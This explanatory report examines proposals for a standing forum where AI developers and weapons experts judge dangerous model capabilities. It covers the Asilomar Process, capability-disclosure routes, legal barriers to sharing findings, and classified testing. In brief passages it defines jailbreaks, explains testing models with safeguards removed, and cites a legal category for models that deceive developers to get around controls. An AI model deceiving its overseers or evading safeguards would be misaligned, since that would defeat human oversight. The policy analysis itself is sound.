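# Standing forums of AI developers and weapons experts: how they can identify dangerous capabilities

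## Why AI developers and weapons experts need a shared forum

A standing forum of AI developers and weapons experts would be a permanent body with fixed members and procedures. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, would meet regularly with outside specialists in security and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Together they would work out which abilities of new models could help someone make or use such weapons, and which of those abilities call for closer study or limits. The proposal took its present form in spring 2026, and its advocates say no existing body does this job.

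A shared forum would bring together knowledge that AI developers and weapons experts mostly hold separately. Developers usually see first what a new model can do, because they train and test it before anyone else has access. But a developer who notices that a model answers hard questions about viruses may not know whether the answers would bring anyone closer to a weapon. Most attempts to make one would fail at a few bottlenecks, and help with the other steps may change very little. People who have worked in weapons laboratories, inspection teams or biodefense programs know a good deal about where those bottlenecks are, but they generally don't have access to unreleased models. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) base their proposal on this division in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, arguing that companies may recognize a new ability first,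 but that weapons and conflict experts are needed to judge when it creates a concrete security risk.

There is some evidence that developers are aware of their lack of weapons expertise. Herzog and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report of 2026, which found that several frontier developers had recently added restrictions to their models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons. A company with this uncertainty may restrict something harmless and useful, or release something that removes a real obstacle to developing a weapon. More testing by its own engineers will not necessarily show which mistake it is making.

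RAND's *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026) recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought a dozen test tubes in a sealed container to a 2023 briefing for officials next door to the White House. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if someone assembled them properly, and Casagrande said that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. A software engineer reading the chatbot conversation would have had no good way to tell whether the recipe was right. The demonstration did not show whether a person without Casagrande's training could have assembled the ingredients, which is the question that matters most for a release decision.

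Weapons experts' knowledge is also incomplete, so even their much better-informed judgments about which obstacles matter are guesses. Successful biological attacks are so rare that there is little record to learn from. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the barriers to such attacks as hard to identify, and AI's effect on those barriers as even harder to establish. People with the motive seldom have the skill, and whether a chatbot closes that gap depends partly on how much of the difficulty lies in finding information. Jasper Götting of the biosecurity organization SecureBio told Transformer that getting a synthesized answer to a typed question is very different from searching for the pieces of information and probably failing.

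### The basic terms

A *capability* is something a model can do, whether or not anyone has asked it to. Developers learn about many capabilities by testing models for them, and these tests are called evaluations.

*Uplift* is how much better a person or group does a harmful task with the model than with the other means available to them. If someone assembles a wardrobe with a knowledgeable friend on the phone, for example, the friend's uplift is measured against the wardrobe the person would have built from the printed leaflet, not against one built with no help at all. People do not always use this baseline. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes uplift as assistance beyond what the user already knows. That definition is looser because it also counts help the user could have got from a library or a search engine.

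Something is *dual-use* if it serves both peaceful and harmful ends, as a lock-picking class can train both locksmiths and burglars. FedScoop reports on DualChem, a test of dual-use chemistry knowledge that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI testing center. Its 600 questions have ambiguous uses. For example, Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, says the same process for synthesizing a protein can produce a good material or a bad one. Scale ran roughly 30 frontier models on the test. They got about half the questions right, and the best got about two thirds. More relevant to a forum, the models' assessments of how serious a question was differed significantly from the experts', and the models mostly answered even when they had identified a question as possibly dual-use. On this evidence, a developer cannot rely on the model itself to do the experts' part of the work.

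A *capability threshold* is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add protections or hold back a model. The legal alcohol limit for drivers is similar, since it is set before anyone drives and applies however sober the driver feels. The protections are called *safeguards*. They include refusals, filters and restricted access, and they keep a model's dangerous abilities from being misused but do not remove them. Both thresholds and safeguards are limited by how well people know which abilities are dangerous.

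### The Asilomar Process

The current proposal grew out of a conference on April 8 and 9, 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, part of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in Monterey, California, held it at the nearby Asilomar Conference Grounds, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 people took part. According to the center's own account, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), they came from frontier developers and the wider AI industry, the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and research institutions. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, gave the keynote, and George C. Lee II, a Middlebury alumnus, helped fund the conference.

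The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CNS Conference Agenda* (2026) names only two speakers from frontier developers. Richard Johnson, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, came from OpenAI, and Paige Kunkle came from Google DeepMind. The other speakers included Patricia Falcone of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Zoe Gastelum of Sandia, Reto Wollenman of the Swiss foreign ministry, and many academics and former officials. The organizers asked the panels for examples of how AI had changed the technical barriers to nuclear and biological weapons, both for states and for other groups. They also asked whether the industry could regulate itself in these fields and how to improve red teaming, in which testers play the part of an attacker.

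*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, by three of the organizers (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026), makes the most detailed case for a forum. It calls for restraint before a technology is already militarized or hard to restrict. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue that AI developers, governments and security experts each know part of what matters, and that a "missing standing forum" would let them combine their knowledge early enough to act on it. Herzog and colleagues add that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models when they needed it. Companies that have held back have done so ad hoc, as Anthropic did when it restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

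Shaw and colleagues want the forum to look beyond the two extremes that they think debate has focused on: human extinction caused by AI, and the "bomb in a cave," in which a terrorist group or weak state uses AI to overcome every material and organizational barrier. They take the second fear seriously, especially in biology, but expect most of the risk to lie in between. A technically advanced country could use AI to get past its remaining bottlenecks, a nuclear-armed state could use it to design more sophisticated warheads, or leaders could misread a warning because of a decision-support system. A forum concerned only with the bomb in a cave could rely on biologists and counterterrorism analysts, but one that covers these other cases needs people who know how state weapons programs work from the inside, and much of what they know is secret.

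On June 18, 2026, the conference secretariat published seven principles, in Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*. Shortened, they run as follows:

1. AI must protect human survival, which includes reinforcing the barriers against the use of nuclear and biological weapons.
2. Humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
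3. The governance of AI must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability.
4. AI developers must help to anticipate and govern the risks.
5. Monitoring and verification with AI must be responsible and ethical.
6. The governance of AI must include the whole world.
7. AI must not enable disinformation about nuclear and biological weapons, or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The secretariat adopted these principles "on the basis of deliberations" among the experts, without a vote by the participants, and published them about ten weeks after the meeting. All five named authors have ties to the James Martin Center. The list is therefore not a commitment signed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind or the Swiss government. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states, which they do not name, have endorsed the need for an ongoing process, but this commits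 a company to much less than endorsing duties would.

In their fourth principle, Berke and colleagues write that frontier developers bear a "special responsibility" because commercial advances may cause shocks to nuclear and biological security before governments are ready for them. Developers should therefore assess emerging capabilities before release and recognize how those capabilities may change incentives or lower the practical barriers to acquiring or using weapons. They should also support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Berke and colleagues describe AI companies as geopolitical actors and ask that the companies' legal, financial and institutional obligations reflect the overriding priority of preventing extinction.

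A company can meet the first obligation alone, but it cannot reliably meet the second, because recognizing a lowered barrier takes expertise that most developers lack. Some have begun to hire for it, but Shaw and colleagues say that few people are qualified and that competition for them is intense. The fourth principle therefore comes close to implying a forum, but none of the seven principles mentions one; the demand for a standing body comes from the organizers' articles. The fourth principle also does not require a developer to report a finding to anyone outside the company, specify who decides that risks have grown, or set any threshold. Berke and colleagues present the list as a first statement, open to refinement, with an agenda for further work. The list is reasonable as an agenda, but nobody could yet check whether a company complies with it.

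The James Martin Center plans to hold a second conference in April 2027 with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Shaw and colleagues want it to reach beyond people who already agree with them, since many firms, investors and researchers do not see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. They also want more participants from outside the powerful Western states. Their model is the Pugwash Conferences, which began bringing scientists together in 1957 to discuss nuclear danger.

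### Why treaty reviews and summits fall short

States already have forums for discussing weapons of mass destruction and, since 2023, for discussing AI. Shaw and colleagues argue that neither kind can do the work they propose for a shared forum of AI developers and weapons experts.

Treaties are hard to apply to AI partly because arms control has worked best on objects that states can define, count and monitor, whereas AI's most important effects may come through the systems it changes. Shaw and colleagues draw here on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on "dual-use deception" holds that restraint gets harder when civilian and military uses look alike and when a technology is deeply integrated into both the economy and the armed forces. AI fits that description very well. The relevant abilities also now emerge inside companies, which are not parties to any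 of these treaties.

Existing arms control institutions are also weak. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on February 5, 2026, with no replacement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no effective means of verification. At the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), negotiators removed all the language about AI from the draft final document, and the treaty's members failed to agree on a final version. Under consensus rules, a few reluctant governments can hold up an agreement that the others support.

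The deleted NPT language is the most concrete evidence in this case, but it may be weaker than it seems, because a conference that could not agree on any final text was unlikely to agree on a new subject. States can also act on AI and nuclear weapons elsewhere. Herzog and colleagues note that the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. But that resolution covers what governments do with their own arsenals. It does not help anyone decide whether a commercial model due out next month reveals too much about weapons, and on that narrower point the argument about treaties seems right.

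The AI summits have the opposite problem. Governments met on AI safety at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and a separate series on military AI went from The Hague to Seoul to A Coruña. Shaw and colleagues credit both series with real work and wide reach, but say they are so broad that nuclear and biological questions can get lost in larger conversations about innovation, safety and military autonomy. Experts have sometimes met alongside a summit to discuss narrower questions. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop in Paris in February 2025 that brought together biosecurity experts, model developers and policymakers, roughly the mix that the Asilomar organizers want. But the workshop was a side event and had no standing membership that could examine the next model.

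A new treaty looks no more promising. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as out of touch with reality. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made such a call to the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He asked for agreements banning the use of AI for biological weapons, common standards for testing models and international reporting of serious incidents. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting; its representative, Michael Kratsios, wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. A forum that advises but does not regulate might be compatible with that position. Lewis's objection does not obviously apply to it either, since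 experts can start meeting before any government ratifies a treaty.

### Would it duplicate what exists?

Shaw and colleagues say their process is meant to "strengthen, not sidestep" the existing forums. They are replying to the obvious worry that there are already enough bodies concerned with AI risk, and that one more would split the attention of the few qualified people. They call the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention indispensable, and claim only that their own process has a narrower focus, moves faster and brings together communities that seldom meet.

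This covers the treaties well enough, but the article leaves out several bodies that already connect AI developers with weapons experts in some way.

The most serious alternative to a new forum is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers give it models before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements allow testing in classified settings. Specialists from across government contribute through a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the Defense Department, the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health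 and the Energy Department with ten of its national laboratories among the founding members in November 2024. More than ten agencies now take part. Since the US government already brings weapons experts and unreleased models together, expanding this arrangement might well be cheaper than creating a new forum for American models and nuclear questions.

But the taskforce does not include the developers, foreign governments or independent experts. The center is also fragile. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials now report informally to a White House office, which critics fear could bring political pressure on its findings. A fuller version of the same Associated Press report, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, adds that the center has no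 permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets about eight times as much.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, has the reverse composition. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a firm must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, and that requirement alone excludes weapons laboratories and universities. The forum runs workstreams on biology, cybersecurity and nuclear matters, so its members evidently see the need. However, its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names officials under its members who are largely heads of policy and public affairs.

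The nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) set up the AIxBio Global Forum in 2024 and describes it as a platform for international experts and policymakers. The forum covers only biology, but it probably comes closest to the global reach the Asilomar organizers hoped for. Chinese, African and Western scientists signed NTI's *AI x Bio Statement* (2025), which was developed in association with the forum, though all signed in a personal capacity.

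None of the five bodies below is fully a standing forum. The Asilomar Process, for example, has met once and has no fixed membership. Developers release new models several times a year, so an annual conference could set standards for judging models but could hardly judge each one.

| Body | Who sits there | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI companies | Weapons experts as members |
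| CAISI (now CAISSI) and its TRAINS taskforce | US agencies and national laboratories; developers supply models | Seats for developers, outside experts or other countries; a permanent leader |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government staff | Joint membership for developers and outside experts |
| AIxBio Global Forum | International biosecurity and AI experts, policymakers | Any remit beyond biology |
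| Asilomar Process | Invited experts from industry, governments, laboratories and universities | Fixed members, procedures and frequent meetings |

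## How developers report a worrying capability

Without a standing forum, an AI company that discovers a worrying capability has no fixed way to report it to outside weapons experts. Where a report goes depends on the company, where it sells its models, and whom its staff know. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) contains the most complete design for a regular reporting process. It draws on interviews with 66 experts and adapts a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who discovers a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, so the maker can fix it before attackers learn of it.

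Unlike a software maker, which can fix a flaw permanently, a developer that withholds a dangerous capability has probably only delayed its spread, because other developers tend to reach the same capability before long. O'Brien and colleagues therefore treat the delay as time to prepare defenses, and they want few people to know about the capability in the meantime.

### The route a report would take

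A report usually starts when the developer's own staff, a contractor, a government tester or an independent researcher tests a model and finds that it can do something new and possibly dangerous. The finder then has to decide whether to report it. Many of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed independently complained that existing definitions of a dangerous capability are too vague to guide that decision. As a result, some companies will report everything to avoid penalties for silence, which will overwhelm the recipient. Others will report nothing because they are unsure whether legal protections cover what they found.

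Even a clear definition could miss some risks. Several interviewees warned that a system that reacts only to sudden jumps will overlook a risk that builds in small steps. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) also warns that a general-purpose AI agent combined with specialized biological software may have abilities that don't show up when testers examine either one alone.

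The report would name the developer and the model and say how sensitive the information is. It would list every dual-use evaluation the developer had run and its results, who did the testing and how much effort they put in. It would also describe current and planned safeguards and the computing power used in training. O'Brien and colleagues would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which rivals and spies would want but defenders mostly don't need. Their list doesn't include a threat model, an account of who might use the ability and which bottleneck it would remove. A weapons expert would look for this first, though a developer may be unable to write it.

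The report would go to a coordinator, preferably a government office, that collects reports, sorts them and passes them on. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that 15 staff and about $8 million a year would be enough to handle 100 to 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. One candidate for this role was the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. It is part of NIST, which is not a regulator, so companies might speak to it more freely. That advantage may have shrunk now that CAISI's officials report informally to the White House.

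O'Brien and colleagues propose sorting reports by urgency, with a scheme adapted from one that US cybersecurity officials use for software flaws. That scheme assigns each flaw a response, such as "track," "attend" or "act," rather than a severity score from one to ten. For AI, the coordinator would consider how many people the capability could hurt and how easily someone could exploit it. The categories would need rough numbers, because one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

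The coordinator would then alert a working group for that type of risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration might lead the nuclear group, the Department of Health and Human Services the biological one, and the Department of Homeland Security the chemical one. Each group would bring together "defenders," meaning anyone able to reduce the harm, including other agencies, outside specialists, companies that sell synthetic DNA, and AI developers. Developers can change or restrict the model faster than anyone else. These groups come closest to a standing forum. If a capability threatened hundreds of lives or more, the matter would also go to the President and the National Security Council.

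O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the process with an imaginary biological design tool. Academics testing it before release find that it has become much better at proposing workable viruses. They tell the company, which tells the coordinator. If the company doesn't pass on the finding, the academics can use a whistleblower channel. The biological group's lead agency confirms the finding in a government laboratory and brings in public health and nonproliferation officials. Over the following months, the group asks the company to limit access, works with DNA suppliers to improve their screening of orders, and explores using the tool to design vaccines. The example makes the experts' job look easier than it would be, because laboratory tests can show that a design works but not whether anyone dangerous could carry it out.

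### How much of this exists

In 2024, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results to the US Department of Commerce, although O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the order's legal basis could support a permanent system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and since then no federal coordinator has had a general duty to receive capability reports.

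Parts of the design have appeared elsewhere. Many developers have voluntary two-way channels with the US government, including with CAISI. The TRAINS taskforce resembles the government half of a working group. California now gives some AI company employees the whistleblower protection that O'Brien and colleagues found missing. But companies and agencies still don't seem to share a scale for sorting capability reports.

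The most progress has been in cybersecurity. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse at the Treasury where companies, infrastructure operators and agencies work together to find and patch software vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also give trusted security specialists access to models with strong hacking skills so the specialists can fix systems before attackers reach them. O'Brien and colleagues had imagined almost exactly this use. Biology and nuclear security have no obvious counterpart, partly because a software patch can't stop a pathogen.

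The first step inside companies may soon become more reliable. Under an accord that President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026, developers will run dedicated systems to monitor what their models can do during training and after release, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, according to Report's *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) adds that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. But these teams and auditors answer to a committee in or beside each company's board, so the accord may produce more findings without bringing any of them to a weapons expert.

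Some people in the industry would rather improve the present channels than build new ones. Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that building on trusted relationships would be faster and more effective than starting institutions from scratch (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). His claim about speed is plausible, but he also said that AI's hacking ability had risen along a visible trend for nearly two years and that policymakers had had little awareness of it. If so, the existing channels either did not carry this information or did not reach the people who needed it.

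### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The industry's main channel is an agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. xAI and the Chinese developers are outside it. The agreement is voluntary: it gives members a protected way to tell each other things but does not oblige them to. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* divides the information into three categories:

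- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, including "jailbreaks," which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse.
- *Threats* are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, and information about who is behind them.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks, or by letting a model act autonomously.

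Security teams at rival firms have shared information about vulnerabilities and threats for decades, because an attacker who breaches one company will often try the next. But to report a capability of concern, a company may have to tell its closest competitors what an unreleased model can do.

Members may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including better evaluations, stronger safeguards and plans for responding to incidents. A company that learns of a rival's surprising result in virology could therefore test its own models for the same ability, but could not use the information to catch up commercially.

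The Frontier Model Forum says in a February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, that members have successfully shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also says the agreement helped members develop guidance and test questions for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity. The May brief adds that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms.

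None of these examples is a capability finding. The update also doesn't count what members shared, so outsiders cannot tell whether any company has ever warned another about a dangerous ability, how quickly it did so, or whether the recipient changed anything. Keeping the findings themselves confidential makes sense, because a public list of the weapons tasks that models do well would be an information hazard. Publishing a yearly count for each category would carry much less risk. Without one, the public has to rely on the statements of an organization funded by its members.

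As of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described sharing information only among its members. It plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to build channels to governments where needed.

Outside experts take part through the workstreams. Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* describes an effort to agree on threat models, evaluations, safeguards and thresholds for biological risk, using the members' own specialists and outside scientists. The nuclear workstream works with researchers and practitioners in nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, specialists also review material before the group publishes it.

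Some outsiders receive funding to build tests. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports support for SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. These scientists can influence what companies test for, but they don't become parties to the agreement. A virologist may therefore write questions that reveal a dangerous ability and never learn how the next unreleased model performed on them.

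### Why companies hold back

Companies have reasons to withhold a finding even when their staff would like to share it. Some reasons apply mainly to telling competitors, and others to telling anyone.

**Antitrust law.** The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and exchanging sensitive business information can be evidence of such an agreement. O'Brien and colleagues point out that news of a dual-use capability may be commercially sensitive by its nature. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission assured companies that sharing technical information about cyber threats would not normally raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this statement as a useful model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities, but notes that it does not settle whether AI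 companies may coordinate on capabilities, output or release dates.

Developers that coordinate with each other risk an antitrust lawsuit. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI development, citing the companies' public statements. That case concerns the pace of development, not private warnings about a biological capability. Officials have been skeptical that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging," and Stanley Woodward of the Justice Department offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. OpenAI says its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't need a waiver.

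Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, it would let AI companies share information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. Lawmakers have reportedly added it to the annual defense bill. The reported list omits nuclear and chemical threats, so the exemption would leave out much of what a standing forum would discuss.

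Antitrust law seems a fairly weak reason for a developer not to tell an independent weapons expert about a worrying capability, since the expert sells no competing model. The antitrust risk is greater if companies discuss findings together, and greatest if they then agree to delay their releases. A forum could lower this risk by having experts question each developer separately and by leaving each company to make its own release decision.

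A developer may worry that a report will later help a regulator or plaintiff show that the developer knew about a danger. Testing can be legally risky too. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model might work out classified nuclear information, and that someone who obtained it by prompting the model could face criminal penalties, though the law is unsettled. Confirming some abilities would require committing a crime, such as making a controlled substance that the model had designed.

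The usual model for a remedy is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber threat information with the government or each other. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the protections include an antitrust exemption, confidential treatment of business information and precedence over conflicting state laws. O'Brien and colleagues want any new law on capability reports to copy these features. A new law would be necessary because the 2015 Act is about cybersecurity. It could cover news of an attack on a developer's servers, but it is unlikely to cover a finding that a model gives good advice on growing a virus.

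The Act is also due to expire on December 11, 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). It lapsed during the government shutdown in fall 2025 and again in early 2026, and Congress has since passed short extensions. The House version of the defense bill would renew it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul has resisted a long renewal unless it comes with new limits on the government's cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. Business groups say the administration has made clear that Gold Eagle depends on the Act. A company deciding whether to rely on a similar safe harbor for biological findings would have reason to ask how long it would last.

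US export controls restrict the transfer of some sensitive technical information abroad, and they can treat sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. Discussing a model's nuclear answers in detail in front of a Swiss or Kenyan expert might therefore require a license. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under export control and antitrust law. Such guidance would reduce the uncertainty, but an international forum would probably still have to keep some technical details out of its meetings.

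**Commercial secrecy.** Companies fear that a recipient will leak trade secrets or embarrass them. O'Brien and colleagues propose exempting trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests and, as with the report form, not collecting information about how a developer achieved a result. Where reporting is voluntary, the government could also sign contracts that limit how it uses a report and who can see it.

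Developers could also give their data to a neutral body that removes the companies' names and publishes only overall patterns. American airlines already pool safety data this way through a program called ASIAS, in which the nonprofit MITRE handles the data. This works less well for frontier AI, because there are so few leading developers that a report of an unusually strong new model might identify its maker even without a name. Pooling could still show that, say, four companies' models had recently passed the same virology test, which would be useful to a forum without embarrassing any one company. It would help little with an urgent finding, because the experts would need to query the model and question its developer directly.

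### What the law requires

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and usually voluntary, from incident reporting, which follows a defined event and is usually compulsory. It argues that voluntary channels are better for warning signs and near misses, and that companies will share less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. That worry is reasonable, but a dangerous capability that nobody has yet misused counts as a warning sign, so under the Forum's division a developer could choose whether to disclose it.

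California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes a similar division for urgent reports. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. Most of the listed incidents involve actual death, injury or other harm. The main exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A test result showing that a model could help a novice with a biological weapon would not count as an incident.

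Other parts of SB 53 may require the developer to disclose such a result later. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks, which include expert-level help with CBRN weapons. It must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The published summary may omit details to protect security or trade secrets, and the developer can publish it on the day of release, too late for an outside expert to advise on whether to release the model.

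New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

The EU code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further on capabilities. Its safety chapter covers the models with the greatest risks. By the time a signatory puts such a model on the European market, it must normally give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, including CBRN risks, and on the evaluations behind its conclusions. It must update the report if later evidence undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. It must report serious incidents separately, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

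| Arrangement | Deadline for incidents | Does it cover a capability found before any harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None | Yes, if a member chooses to share it |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Partly, through risk summaries, mostly at release |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours | Partly, much as in California |
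| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days | Yes, in a report due when the model reaches the market |

Meta declined to sign the EU code, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Even signatories' reports are tied to the date of sale. If a developer discovers six months before that date that its model removes a real obstacle to making a weapon, these rules generally don't require it to tell a government straight away, and none requires it to ask a weapons expert whether the discovery is as serious as it looks.

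## Testing models against classified weapons knowledge

A weapons expert may not be legally allowed to answer a developer's question about a finding. Suppose a model describes a step in building a nuclear weapon, and the developer shows the description to someone who spent a career in a weapons laboratory. The expert would reveal a secret by confirming the description, or part of one by pointing out a mistake.

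Marking a model's answers right or wrong can reveal classified information, even without any explanation. A single mark reveals little, but twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one possibility from about a million. A long test with every answer marked would come close to being an answer key for the developer and for anyone who broke into its systems. Experts who grade a model in secret can therefore often share only a broad judgment, and the company has to decide whether to release the model without being able to check that judgment.

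### Restricted Data and security clearances

Most US government secrets became secret when an official classified them, and officials can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, set a stricter rule for nuclear weapons information by creating a category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of the enriched uranium and plutonium they need, and on the use of those materials to produce energy, except what the government has since released. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the Act applies from the moment the information exists, no matter who thought of it.

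The government tested the limits of this rule in 1979, when it sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb. The writer, Howard Morland, had assembled it from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked publication for several months, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so the courts never settled whether the rule can bind a private person who assembles public facts. Language models also assemble answers from public text. This is one reason for the legal doubt that O'Brien and colleagues raised about prompting a model for nuclear secrets, and that doubt gives a company good reason not to run such a test alone.

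Biology has no equivalent category. A virologist outside government can usually tell whether a laboratory procedure would work, and mostly withholds dangerous details out of professional caution. Much of what is secret in biology is intelligence about who is trying to make a weapon and how. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that the companies that need this knowledge of how hostile groups seek dangerous abilities still cannot get it. A developer can find someone to grade its model's biology answers fairly easily, but will have more trouble getting a realistic threat model.

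To see Restricted Data, a person needs a work-related reason for seeing the particular information and a security clearance, which is an official finding, after a background investigation, that the person can be trusted with secrets. The Department of Energy runs its own clearance system for nuclear information, and the higher level is called "Q." Getting a clearance often takes many months, and only US citizens qualify, with narrow exceptions.

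AI companies hire researchers from all over the world, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The engineer who best understands why a model gave a certain answer may therefore lack the clearance to discuss it with weapons experts. A cleared colleague can go instead, but can't tell the rest of the team exactly what to fix. Hersman expects the cleared group at AI companies to remain small, and thinks it would be neither realistic nor appropriate to spread sensitive information widely in companies with foreign staff. A 1958 agreement lets the US and British governments exchange nuclear weapons information, but it doesn't give access to a British engineer at an American AI company.

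### Taking the model to the experts

Companies usually give the government access to the model, so the government doesn't have to share classified information with them. Cleared specialists question the model in a secure facility, then tell the company whatever they are free to disclose.

In the United States, CAISI arranges much of this testing. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, some of the models CAISI had evaluated by then were advanced and still unreleased. NIST's total for these evaluations covers every subject and has no separate count for weapons or for tests in classified settings.

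The versions with weakened safeguards matter because a normal model's refusal shows only that the safeguard worked on that occasion. The model may still have the dangerous ability, and someone who stole the model or found a good jailbreak could use it. Testing both versions distinguishes what the model can do from how well the company's safeguards work.

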